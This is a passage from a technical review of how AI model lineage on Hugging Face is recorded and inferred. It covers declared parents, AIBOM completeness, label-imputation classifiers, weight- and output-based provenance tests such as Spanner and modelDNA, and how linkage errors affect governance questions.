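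These percentages also don't measure recall, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to name. If 40% of all models were trained from scratch, a field filled in for 30% of all models would cover half of the models that have a parent. The true share trained from scratch isn't known, but it may be substantial. Ajibode and colleagues counted 48,168 reinforcement-learning models among the 515,480 with a task label, and developers often train small models of this kind from scratch.

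Models that don't name a parent are also easy to confuse with models that have no card. A model without a card has no base_model field, but cards often lack the field too. Horwitz and colleagues write in one place that over 50% of models lack a card and in another that over 60% do, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a card, since the shortest one Laufer and colleagues counted has 11 characters. If 67% of models have a card and at most 30% name a parent, more than half of all cards don't name one.

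### Who documents their models

Popular models tend to have better documentation, so a study's cut-off for popularity can change its results greatly. Horwitz and colleagues found licence details for only 8% of models on the site. Ajibode and colleagues found a licence for 41% of their language models, after searching the tags, the structured part of the card, the configuration file and the card's text. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports a licence for 73% of models with more than 100 downloads.

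Laufer and colleagues found that derived models tend to have shorter model cards than their parents, with more text from templates and automatic tools. Cards may therefore be least informative for the models where a record of ancestry is most needed.

Erfan and colleagues also found that models with one kind of documentation tend to have other kinds too. Of the models whose records link to a paper, 65% also list a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. About 19% of the models have no licence, dataset or paper on record, even though each has more than 100 downloads.

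Their main subject was the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that went into an AI system. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to generate AIBOMs for 97,940 models, or 3.3% of the 2,942,466 on the site at the time. The tool scores each AIBOM out of 100 for completeness. The average was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

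| Information | AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The score is generous in some respects. Every AIBOM gets 20 points for required fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which the tool can fill in for any model. Nearly every AIBOM also gets credit for a description, although only 211 descriptions are more than placeholder text.

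The zeros probably reflect the tool's limitations more than uploaders' omissions. None of the 97,940 AIBOMs includes an evaluation metric, yet Horwitz and colleagues found that some models on the site, though fewer than 15%, do report their accuracy. At least one of those models is probably among the most downloaded. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

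The main problem for lineage is that the fields they checked don't include the parent model. The 269 models with the top score include many quantized or republished versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. An AIBOM for one of these could reach the top score without naming the parent model.

### How often the named parent is wrong

Coverage counts every uploader who names a parent, even if the parent is wrong. Horwitz and colleagues treat declared parents as ground truth when they test other ways of finding links. Ajibode and colleagues also rely on declared parents, but warn that a developer may copy a configuration file from a sibling model and forget to update the file's record of where the weights came from.

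Copied cards could cause the same problem. Suppose somebody fine-tunes Llama, and somebody else quantizes the result and reuses its card. The card still names Llama as the parent, so a map would place the quantized model in the right family but show it as a sibling of the fine-tuned model instead of its child. In the previous section's expert check, too, the evidence identified a family far more often than a single parent.

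Upload dates provide a partial test of declared links. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was older than the child in 99.73% of more than 400,000 links. The other 1,100 or so are worth checking, though a parent's developer may have uploaded it late. Passing the test is weak evidence that a link is correct, because uploaders normally choose from models that already exist. Someone who names the wrong version of Llama will almost always pass. The dates also can't show which of two models came first if both were created before 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began recording creation times. Laufer and colleagues note that it gave every earlier model that date.

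Another test is to compare two records of the same parent. Ajibode and colleagues found no disagreements between a model's configuration file and its card when both gave a parent. This is some evidence against typing errors, but they don't report how many models they could compare. The two records may also share a mistake if the same program wrote both or if the uploader copied both files from another model.

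Some declared parents no longer exist. Of the 33,870 parent models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 (4.8%) had been deleted. The worst case was runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5, an image generator that 3,038 links still pointed to. The researchers restored it to their graph by hand. Software that discards links to missing pages would have removed all of these links, although many may well be correct.

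None of these tests measures the precision of declared links. To estimate it, researchers could draw a random sample of links and compare the weights of the two models in each link. The sample should include obscure models, since popular ones have better documentation and probably more users who would notice a mistake.

### Copying labels from sibling models

When a model's page lacks a licence or some other label, the simplest guess is the label that most of its siblings have. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on groups of siblings that have no children, which include 79% of models, and compared it with always guessing the most common label overall.

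| Missing label | Most common label overall | Most common among siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 60% | 79% |
| Software library | 81% | 84% |
| Architecture | 66% | 81% |
| Licence | 49% | 85% |
| Relation to parent | 61% | 80% |

This works partly because developers who adapt the same model tend to make similar changes. Laufer and colleagues compared the tags and other metadata of related models and found that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Licences, for instance, tend to become more permissive from parent to child, so copying the parent's licence would often give the wrong answer. The 85% may also partly reflect groups in which one person uploaded many models under the same licence, which makes each licence easy to predict from the others.

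A similar method can estimate test scores. The Mistral-7B family has about 17,500 models, but Horwitz and colleagues had results for only 300 of them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of the five nearest models with known results gave a typical error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the baseline. They also report results for a second test, HellaSwag, but these are all round numbers that change in nearly even steps, so they may be placeholders.

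These methods need an existing family tree. The software finds a model's siblings through the parent named on the model's page, so sibling votes can't help the 70% or more of models with no declared parent. The methods also only fill in labels and never propose a parent.

### SemFin, a classifier that always answers

Ajibode and colleagues built SemFin to predict labels for a model without using the model's relatives. The labels are task, licence, architecture, software library and "reuse method", meaning how the developer derived the model. Like the sibling votes, SemFin doesn't predict the parent.

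To train it, the researchers needed models whose reuse method was already known, so they looked for keywords such as "lora" for adapters, "4bit" for quantization and "chat" for fine-tuning. Their script searches the configuration file, then the tags, then the model's name, and stops at the first source with a match. If the file or the tags match several methods, it chooses the most drastic one, such as merging over quantization. In a name, it uses the last keyword, so it labels unsloth/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit as quantized, although the name also mentions distillation. The script found a method for 150,044 of the 317,133 models, or 47%, and about two thirds of these were fine-tuned.

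SemFin then describes each model by its tags and the names of the entries in its configuration file, but not the entries' values. If a file has an entry called "quantization_config.bits", somebody probably quantized the model, whatever the number of bits. The researchers dropped entries that most models share, kept the most frequent remaining ones for each reuse method, and removed words that give away an answer, such as "finetune". This left 408 features, with rare features counting for more than common ones. A separate classifier made of many decision trees predicts each of the five labels.

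For the final test, they held back 16,579 of the 82,892 models that had all five labels. They compared SemFin with their own versions of two methods that use relatives: the sibling vote and a vote among the five nearest labelled models in the family.

| Label | Nearest relatives | Siblings | SemFin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 75.3% | 82.1% | 91.3% |
| Licence | 67.6% | 65.3% | 74.2% |
| Reuse method | 56.0% | 68.0% | 83.2% |
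| Architecture | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Software library | 94.4% | 95.0% | 94.5% |

The figures for the older methods cover only the models for which those methods produced an answer. Ajibode and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, which counts a missing answer as wrong. SemFin's largest advantage, 31.4 percentage points on reuse methods, comes from this comparison.

Three of the five labels are rarely missing in this collection. Every model has a task label, because the researchers removed models without one. Every configuration file includes the architecture, and 98% of models have a library label. SemFin is therefore useful here mainly for licences and reuse methods, the two labels it predicts least accurately.

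The comparison may also be less favourable to the older methods than Ajibode and colleagues believe. They write that these methods did better in their test than in the original study by Horwitz and colleagues. For sibling votes, this is true of tasks, architectures and libraries, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65% for licences and from 80% to 68% for the relation to the parent. Ajibode and colleagues cite a rise from 49% to 67% on licences as evidence of improvement, but the 49% seems to be the original study's result for always guessing the most common licence. The two studies used different models and defined siblings differently, so it isn't clear which method would be more accurate on the same data.

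SemFin labels every model that has a configuration file, while the sibling vote gave no answer for 16.6% of the test models. Full coverage can be a drawback for a map because it can add more false labels. Suppose one method labels 80 out of 100 models and gets 76 right, while another labels all 100 and gets 80 right. The second method scores higher if blanks count as errors, but it puts 20 false labels on the map, compared with four for the first. Classifiers like SemFin's can estimate a probability for each label, so SemFin's developers could leave doubtful cases blank or send them to a person, as Fellegi and Sunter did with uncertain matches.

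### Whether unlabelled models resemble labelled ones

Ajibode and colleagues used SemFin to label the 167,089 models for which the keyword search had found no reuse method. They then counted traceable chains, which are paths from a starting model to a model with no children where every step has a reuse method. For merged models, they kept only the most downloaded parent. The number of traceable chains rose 314%, from 31,795 to 131,788. They report this as a 75.9% expansion, but that figure is the new chains' share of the final total. Their 53.6% expansion in licence chains is also a share of the final total. The number of licence chains rose 115%, from 60,965 to 131,356.

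The increase doesn't include any newly discovered parents, because the links came from the configuration files and cards, and SemFin only added labels to them. Some of those labels are certainly wrong. If SemFin were as accurate on these models as on the test set, about 28,000 of the 167,089 models would have the wrong reuse method. At that accuracy, and with independent errors, both predictions in a chain of two would be right only 69% of the time.

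The researchers expect such errors to have little effect on overall trends. That would be reasonable if the unlabelled models were a random sample of all models, but they are the ones with no recognised keyword in their configuration file, tags or name, and some methods leave such keywords more often than others. Merging software, for instance, usually tags its output, so most merged models probably had a label already. Consistent with this, adding the predictions hardly changed the number of models in chains that consist only of merging.

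| Only method in the chain | Share of chains before | Share after | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 39.1% | 56.6% | 13,668 | 79,062 |
| Quantization | 28.9% | 14.6% | 9,303 | 19,769 |
| Merging | 16.8% | 4.4% | 6,150 | 6,443 |
| Adapters and similar methods | 1.5% | 6.9% | 483 | 9,467 |
| Distillation | 1.7% | 3.6% | 547 | 5,023 |
| Pruning | 0.3% | 2.5% | 91 | 3,493 |

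The growth in pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, is harder to believe. Developers who prune a model may rarely mention it, but a fairly accurate classifier could also produce the same increase by mistake. Suppose that 400 of 100,000 models are pruned, about the same share as among models with keyword labels, and that a classifier recognises 80% of them but wrongly labels 2% of the other models as pruned. It would label 2,312 models as pruned, or 2.3% of the total, but only 320 of those would actually be pruned.

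The researchers' handling of rare labels makes this more likely. They tested a version of the classifier trained with heavier penalties for mistakes on rare labels, which makes it predict those labels more readily, including when they are wrong. In cross-validation, this version raised the average accuracy across reuse methods from 66.7% to 82.3% but lowered the share of models labeled correctly from 91.4% to 77.3%. The researchers prioritize the average because they built SemFin for rare labels.

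Errors can also make model histories look more varied than they are. Ajibode and colleagues report 86 sequences of methods that appeared only after SemFin filled in the labels. If a developer fine-tunes a model three times and SemFin labels the middle step as pruning, the chain is recorded as fine-tuning, pruning, fine-tuning. A few such mistakes among 130,000 chains are enough to create sequences that nobody has used.

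The test is also somewhat circular. The keyword script and SemFin both use configuration files and tags, and although the researchers removed the exact answers from SemFin's features, they kept longer terms that contain them. SemFin can therefore score well by relearning the keyword rules, which by definition found nothing in the models it later had to label. The test models also differed from those models in having all five labels. Models documented in one respect tend to be documented in others, so the test models' tags are probably more informative than those of a typical unlabelled model.

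Every derived model was made in some way, even if nobody recorded how, but a model without a stated licence may not have one to recover. Default copyright would then apply, and Jewitt and colleagues explain that this gives nobody except the author permission to use, modify or distribute the work. If SemFin predicts "apache-2.0" for such a model, the prediction reflects what the uploaders of similar models chose, but it doesn't give anyone permission to use this one.

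Manually checking a few hundred of the 167,089 models for which the map uses predicted reuse methods would show how accurate those predictions are. The sample should include extra models from the supposedly pruned and distilled groups. The researchers did inspect 384 random models by hand, and they later describe this as validation, but they did it to find more keywords.

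## Parentage inferred from weights and outputs

Software can also look for a model's parent by comparing models directly instead of reading what the uploader declared. Some methods need the weights of both models. Others need only the models' outputs, so they work even on models that a company offers online without publishing the weights.

### Why fine-tuning leaves a trace

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so the weights of two independently trained models end up far apart even if the models share a design. Fine-tuning starts with the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) trained ten image models from scratch and fine-tuned each in 24 ways. The straight-line distance between two of the original models, with every weight treated as a coordinate, averaged 2,753. Fine-tuned models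 with reasonable accuracy were on average 325 from their parents. The distance from the parent depended heavily on the training algorithm, averaging 448 with AdamW and 3.2 with SGD.

Another measure is the cosine of the angle between two models' weights, with each set of weights treated as a direction in a space with billions of dimensions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at a right angle. Two random directions in such a large space are almost always close to a right angle, so unrelated models should have a cosine near 0. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* a cosine of 0.998 between the language model Mistral-7B and a quantized copy of it, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

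The order of the neurons can also help identify a model's parent. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but moves the weights to different places in the file. There is no reason to expect independently trained models to share an order. A fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's order, as Horwitz and colleagues point out, so software can compare members of a family weight by weight.

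Parentage becomes harder to detect after enough training. In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) followed two training runs of a small language model, Pythia-410M, that started from the same weights and used nearly identical data. Ritch's distance measure ranges from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.571 for models with nothing in common. The distance between the two runs reached 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 after 143,000. Ordinary fine-tuning stops long before models grow that far apart. In Ritch's data, the median distance between a fine-tuned model and its relative was 0.14, compared with 1.44 when developers continued a model's original training on large amounts of text.

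### Measuring distance between models of different sizes

Software can't compare two models weight by weight if they have different shapes. Ritch's method, Spanner, gets around this by describing each layer in terms of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. For each layer, it calculates how strongly the layer connects every token to every other, using only tokens that all the models share. It then compresses the result into a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the model's size. The lists from all of a model's layers span a subspace, much as two arrows span a plane. The distance D is the angle between the subspaces of two models, A and B:

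D = arccos(overlap / √(r_A × r_B))

Here r is the number of dimensions in each subspace, and the overlap measures how much of those subspaces the two models share. Removing 4 of a model's 28 layers leaves the two versions with 24 in common, so D is arccos(24/√(28 × 24)), or 0.388. Ritch tried this on a small Qwen model and measured the same value. Duplicating or reordering layers doesn't change D.

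Ritch tested Spanner on 83 parent-child pairs documented by the models' developers or created for the test, and on 2,625 pairs of unrelated models from different laboratories. With a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated pairs, Spanner found 82 of the 83 parent-child pairs. When the unrelated pairs also included models from the same laboratory, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, it found 78. These are very good results, but a 1% error rate would produce 1,000 false links among 100,000 unrelated pairs.

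Computing time and cost are no longer much of an obstacle. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each would take about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting the time to download them. An earlier method, AWM, would take 86 days and $3,704.

### The Pangu dispute

A similarity score means little unless readers know how unrelated models score on the same measure. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group reported in July 2025 a similarity of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen. The repository containing the analysis was later taken down, and no neutral party could rerun it.

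The group had measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, which gives one curve per model from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two models' curves was 0.927. Unrelated models typically scored about 0.3 to 0.7, and models known to be related scored above 0.9. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore within the normal range for unrelated models, whereas a cosine of 0.6 between the full weights of two models would be strong evidence of common descent.

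A score of 0.927 looks suspicious against a typical range of 0.3 to 0.7, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The range doesn't show how often unrelated pairs exceed 0.9, and estimating that would require many pairs. Those pairs should also resemble the disputed one in size and design. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cites evidence that the weights of models with the same architecture converge towards a shared region, which could make some unrelated pairs look closer than others. If somebody compares a model with hundreds of others and reports only the closest match, a high score is more likely to be a coincidence.

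### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly in response to this dispute. It compares a model with a reference set of 37 foundation models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and reports each score alongside the scores of unrelated pairs. They set the thresholds to guard against false accusations, which they consider worse than missed links.

The software starts by reading 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights from each large matrix, or about half a million weights per matrix. The matrix's role, layer number and size determine the blocks' positions, so the software reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape. Sampling a model with 7 billion weights this way takes around two minutes and requires downloading 100–300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

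It then calculates four signals:

| Signal | What the software compares |
|---|---|
| Spread | How widely the weights vary in each layer, as in the Pangu analysis |
| Small vectors | The short lists of numbers that rescale or shift values between layers |
| Direction | The cosine between the sampled weights |
| Spectrum | How strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in its main directions |

A logistic model multiplies each of the four signals by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Bin Adil and Aamir set the weights using artificial families of models with known parentage. None of the weights can be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability.

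If the software can't calculate a signal, for example because two models have different shapes, it uses the average for unrelated pairs. Using a value typical of unrelated models counts slightly against a match, although Bin Adil and Aamir write that a missing signal counts neither for nor against one. The substitution fits their aim of avoiding false accusations, but it will also hide some true links.

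If the probability is 0.90 or above, the software reports a match and classifies it, for instance as a fine-tuned model or a quantized copy. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. If two members of the same family score within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie. If it finds strong matches in two different families, it reports a "likely merge".

### What zero errors in 107 pairs can show

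To test modelDNA, Bin Adil and Aamir assembled LineageBench, a set of 15 models whose developers had documented their parentage in reports, release notes or model cards. They compared each model with eight candidate parents. They scored 13 of the 15, and the true parent ranked first for all 13. The lowest probability for a true pair was 0.943, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached the 0.90 threshold.

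They left out the other two models because they expected modelDNA to fail on them. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The other model was a quantized copy in a format that modelDNA can't fully read, and the tool ranked its true parent first but didn't give a verdict. A user who scanned all 15 models would have received a match or at least the right family for 13 of them (87%).

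The margin between related and unrelated pairs was also narrower than Bin Adil and Aamir suggest. The highest score they report for an unrelated pair is 0.66, although they write that no pair fell in the inconclusive band between 0.50 and 0.90. Under the software's rules, a score of 0.66 would produce a suggestive verdict.

The larger problem is that the test was small. If the pairs are independent and the actual false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives in 107 pairs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁷, which is 5% when p is about 2.8%. So at 95% confidence, the test can't rule out any rate below 2.8%. At that rate, comparing 100,000 unrelated pairs would produce about 2,800 false links, and a collection of only 448 unrelated models contains that many pairs. Scanning one model against all 37 reference models would produce about one false match on average, and if the model also had a true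 match in another family, modelDNA would report a likely merge.

The real rate may be far lower, but only a larger test could show it. Testing about 3,000 independent unrelated pairs without an error would lower the upper limit to 0.1%. The 107 pairs reuse the same 13 models and eight candidates, so they aren't independent and provide less information than the calculation assumes. By the same calculation, finding all 13 true pairs is compatible with a recall as low as 79%. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the result as no errors at this scale and plan a larger benchmark.

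A tool can identify a model's parent correctly but mislabel how the two are related. Fine-tuning changed one LineageBench model, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, so little that its cosine similarity with Llama 2 was 0.9998, and modelDNA classified it as a quantized copy. A map that used this result would show the right parent but label the link as quantization instead of fine-tuning.

### Tests that need only outputs

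In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give models the same thousands of random prompts and count how often two models choose the same next token. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way.

Unrelated models also often choose the same token, so the researchers measure how often the suspected child matches a set of control models. Their software identifies a candidate as the parent only if that candidate matches the child significantly more often than every other model does. It also adjusts for the number of comparisons, because running many tests would otherwise turn up some differences by chance.

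They tried this on two collections from Hugging Face, one of models with 1–4 billion weights and the other of smaller models.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts raise recall but lower precision, because the test detects unusual similarity, which can have causes other than descent. For example, a child model might match a candidate on 38% of prompts and the closest control on 35%. That gap is not statistically significant with 1,000 prompts (p = 0.08), but it is with 3,000 (p = 0.008), so the software names the candidate as the parent. But the child and candidate could match more often because they learned from similar data.

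Good controls are therefore essential. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. The smaller models include some specialised in subjects such as medicine and programming, and two programming models will look suspiciously alike if all the controls are general-purpose.

*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reran this test on 176 language models from 16 families. The test found 146 of 160 true pairs (91%) and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. That puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate at about 0.2%, or 200 false links per 100,000 unrelated pairs, again assuming the pairs are independent. This is stronger evidence of a low error rate than modelDNA's perfect score.

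A model may have several ancestors among the candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for all of them. The software measures how much each candidate's outputs differ from the target's. It then repeatedly shuffles the scores among the candidates to test whether the closest one stands out more than it would by chance. If it does, the software adds that candidate to the list of likely ancestors, removes it from the pool and repeats the test until no remaining candidate stands out.

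When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list included both in 96% of cases and contained 2.1 models on average, or about one wrong model for every six or seven lists. The two ancestors are successive generations, such as a parent and a grandparent, so the result doesn't show that the method can find both parents of a merged model.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, with enough prompts, the list will include every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee can't cover an ancestor whose outputs are no closer to the target's than an unrelated model's are, because the software would stop before reaching it. The guarantee also doesn't rule out wrong models on the list. To show that there are none, they have to assume that every true ancestor is closer to the target than every unrelated candidate.

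Testing the whole pool together avoids the false matches that accumulate when pairs are tested separately. If a test wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs, a model with no ancestors among 50 candidates has a 39% chance of at least one false match. Qiu and colleagues found this problem with REEF, a method that compares models' internal activity. With 50 candidates, REEF correctly reported no match for only about 10% of the models that had no ancestor in the pool. They label this figure recall for derived models, but their explanation makes sense only if it refers to the models with no ancestor.

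### Which of two relatives is the parent

The distance between two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) introduced MoTHer, an early method for recovering whole family trees from weights. MoTHer uses distances to sort models into families and then looks for the tree with the shortest links within each family. It chooses the direction of each link using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, on the assumption that kurtosis changes steadily from one generation to the next.

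Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, start with a known child and a list of possible parents. For each candidate, they estimate what its output would be if its weights changed to the child's:

estimated output = candidate's output + gradient × (child's weights − candidate's weights)

The gradient describes how the candidate's output responds to a small change in each weight. If the candidate is the true parent, the change in weights is small and the estimate should be close to the child's real output. Yu and Wang also trained a neural network to recognise parents. In a demonstration with 300 networks, it identified every parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. But someone still has to list the possible parents.

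Li and colleagues work out which of two related models is the parent by adding a third member of the family, a "witness". When developers fine-tune one parent on two different datasets, the children's weights move in unrelated directions, so the angle between the children, measured at the parent, is close to 90 degrees. Measured at one of the children, the angle between the parent and the other child is much smaller, about 45 degrees if both children moved equally far. The software measures the angle at each of the two models and picks the one with the wider angle as the parent. In the language models they tested, the average cosine of the angle was 0.023 at the parent and 0.553 at the child.

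The rule can fail if the two children changed in similar ways, or if one changed much less than the other. Let ρ be the cosine between the two changes, and λ the size of the child's change divided by the witness's. The rule is correct when ρ is less than λ/2. If the child changed a tenth as much as the witness, a cosine of just 0.06 reverses the result.

With one witness, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of cases, compared with 74.4% for MoTHer's kurtosis rule and 50% for guessing. Averaging over all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4%. Li and colleagues used uploaders' declarations as the correct answers, and almost every pair consisted of a foundation model and a direct descendant. They tested only five longer chains, all of which they had trained themselves, and the method ordered the models correctly in all five.

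For most models on Hugging Face, the upload date is a simpler way to tell which model is the parent, since declared parents are nearly always older than their children. The angles are most useful when the dates are missing or unreliable, such as when somebody has re-uploaded an old model.

### Finding the exact parent among siblings

An automated method can identify the right model family but the wrong parent. If a developer fine-tunes a model several times with slightly different settings, the resulting models may be closer to each other than to their parent. Horwitz and colleagues call this pattern a fan. They contrast it with a snake, a series of versions saved during one training run, where each version's parent is the one before it.

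Their software tells the two apart from a model's five nearest neighbours. If the closest neighbours in weights are also the closest in upload time, it treats the pattern as a snake and chooses the nearest earlier model as the parent. Otherwise it treats the pattern as a fan and chooses the oldest of the neighbours. It also assumes that exact copies and quantized models have no children, which is true of 99.41% of the quantized models in their data. The table compares how often the software and MoTHer found the declared parent in three families.

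| Family | MoTHer | Horwitz and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 51% | 85% |

Much of this improvement comes from rules based on how people use Hugging Face. Without the rule about quantized models, accuracy in the Llama family falls from 80% to 37%. Horwitz and colleagues write that every rule contributes, but removing the one about exact copies raises accuracy on Stable Diffusion from 85% to 89%.

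The test was also easier than the real task in some respects. The researchers gave the software the parents of merged models where these were known. To limit downloads, they kept at most three children of each model that had no children of their own, so the test doesn't show how well the rules work when a parent has hundreds of children. They treated the parents declared by uploaders as the correct answers, so some apparent errors may be the uploaders' mistakes.

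MoTHer's results vary even more with the kind of family. Falk and colleagues tested it on sets of ten original image models, each with 12 descendants. In the first set, the descendants were successive versions from a single training run. In the others, the descendants differed in one training choice, such as the random seed, which determines the random numbers used in training. Each set has 120 true links, so readers can calculate how many MoTHer found from the published F1 scores.

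| What differed between the descendants | Correct links | F1 | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 98 of 120 | 0.82 | 99.7% |
| Random seed | 11 | 0.09 | 98.7% |
| Size of each training step | 10 | 0.08 | 98.7% |
| Design of the final layer | 9 | 0.08 | 98.7% |
| Training algorithm | 0 | 0 | 98.6% |

A map with no links would have a plain accuracy of 99.3%, higher than MoTHer's in four of the five tests. Most of MoTHer's errors are probably within the right families, because the original models are far apart.

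Witness Overlap can also help distinguish parent-child pairs from sibling pairs. The angle is wide at a parent and narrow at a child, so two siblings should both have narrow angles. On language models, this gave a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, the average of the success rates on parent-child pairs and sibling pairs. A family with one parent and ten children contains ten parent-child pairs but 45 sibling pairs. If both success rates were 82.4%, the software would find about eight of the ten true links and wrongly add about eight links between siblings, so about half of its links would be correct.

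The same difficulty affects checks of declared parents. Ritch compared 101 models with the parents named on their Hugging Face pages, and two were as far from those parents as unrelated models are from each other. One of the two has 0.5 billion weights, and its page names a 1-billion-weight Llama as its parent. It may be a smaller version of that Llama that underwent long retraining, and Spanner can miss the parentage of such models. Ritch doesn't claim that the declarations are wrong.

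Ritch also found 11 models that were close to their declared parent but much closer to another member of the family. Eight came from one project and named Qwen3-1.7B as their parent. Their weights differed from Qwen3-1.7B's by about 9.5%, but from Qwen3-1.7B-Base's by only 0.09%. A test that checked only whether each model was related to its declared parent would have passed all 11. The sample wasn't random, so these counts don't give an error rate for Hugging Face as a whole.

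### Distillation, pruning, merging and missing parents

Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. In Ritch's data, the median distance between student and teacher was 1.568, the same as between unrelated models. This is correct for a map that shows only inherited weights, but a map that also includes distillation needs other evidence.

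Ritch recommends combining Spanner with PhyloLM, which compares outputs, but PhyloLM didn't clearly detect distillation either. Distillation should have brought the students closer to their teacher, but their median distance from it was 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the models they had started from. The test covered only seven cases, and the results varied widely. PhyloLM also places unrelated models from the same laboratory closer together (0.78) than unrelated models from different laboratories (1.16), so similar outputs may just reflect similar training.

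Pruning can hide a real parent. Spanner missed one pair out of 83, Llama-3.2-1B and its parent, Llama-3.1-8B. Meta had pruned the larger model and then trained the result at length by distillation. The distance between the two was 1.565, barely below the figure for unrelated models. Distances were smaller after pruning alone, with a median of 1.056 for three models that had lost part of each layer. PhyloLM, which compares outputs, did better on pruning followed by distillation. Its median distance for two such pairs was 0.44, well below its figures for unrelated models, so outputs can reveal some links that the weights no longer show.

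Merged models are a problem for any method that looks for a single parent. modelDNA can estimate how much each parent contributed, because most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights. If y is a sample of the merged model's weights and x₁, x₂ and so on are the same samples from its parents, then:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where the α values add up to 1

The parents usually share a foundation model and are almost identical, so the α values are hard to determine directly. The software therefore subtracts the foundation model's weights and compares only the changes, which tend to point in different directions.

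The software estimated the shares of Monarch-7B's parents at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, close to the 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in the developer's published recipe, but it still labelled the case ambiguous. It calls a model a merge only if the mixture fits much better than the best single parent, because adding a second candidate always improves the fit a little. Two of Monarch's parents had changed in nearly the same way, and the merging method had added noise, so the improvement fell short of the threshold.

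This method works only if the user supplies the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B alone, and when the candidate list included Monarch-7B, the software gave it a share of 1.000. When the list contained only older ancestors, the software divided the shares among them and gave one grandparent 0.44. The software didn't label AlphaMonarch-7B a merge, but anyone who read the shares as the proportions of a merge would have identified the wrong parents.

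Methods that choose from a list of candidates can't identify a parent that isn't on it. The best match may then be a grandparent or a sibling, and its score may be high because the two models really are related. Some parents are missing from the lists that weight-based methods use because their weights were never published or the models have been deleted. "No match" therefore means only that the software found no match among the models it checked. Deliberate concealment can also defeat fingerprints that survive ordinary fine-tuning.

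## How wrong links change the answers that governance needs

Questions about a model's origin usually go back further than its parent. To find where a flaw came from, a regulator may have to follow four links back. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. In practice errors are often related, because one program or one uploader may have written every link in a chain. The chance that the whole chain is right can then range from 60%, if no chain contains more than one error, to 90%, if errors always occur together.

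A chain with a wrong link can still lead to the right foundation model. If an uploader names the grandparent instead of the parent, the map omits a generation but still places the model in the right family. The 66% figure therefore matters most for questions that depend on every link, such as which licences apply.

A false link between two families does much more damage. Suppose a map correctly shows one family of 1,000 models and another of 500, each as a tree. Adding one false link between them creates 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 false pairs of relatives. The map now has 1,499 links, of which 1,498 are true, so its precision is 99.93%. But 44% of the pairs it shows as related are unrelated. A missing link can do as much damage. If it splits a real family of 1,500 into groups of 1,000 and 500, the map loses 500,000 true pairs.

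The number of errors also depends on where the false link falls. If it makes the smaller family's founder a child of a model three generations below the larger family's founder, each of the 500 models in the smaller family gains four false ancestors, for a total of 2,000 false ancestor–descendant pairs. If it gives a wrong parent to a model with no children, only that model's ancestry is wrong.

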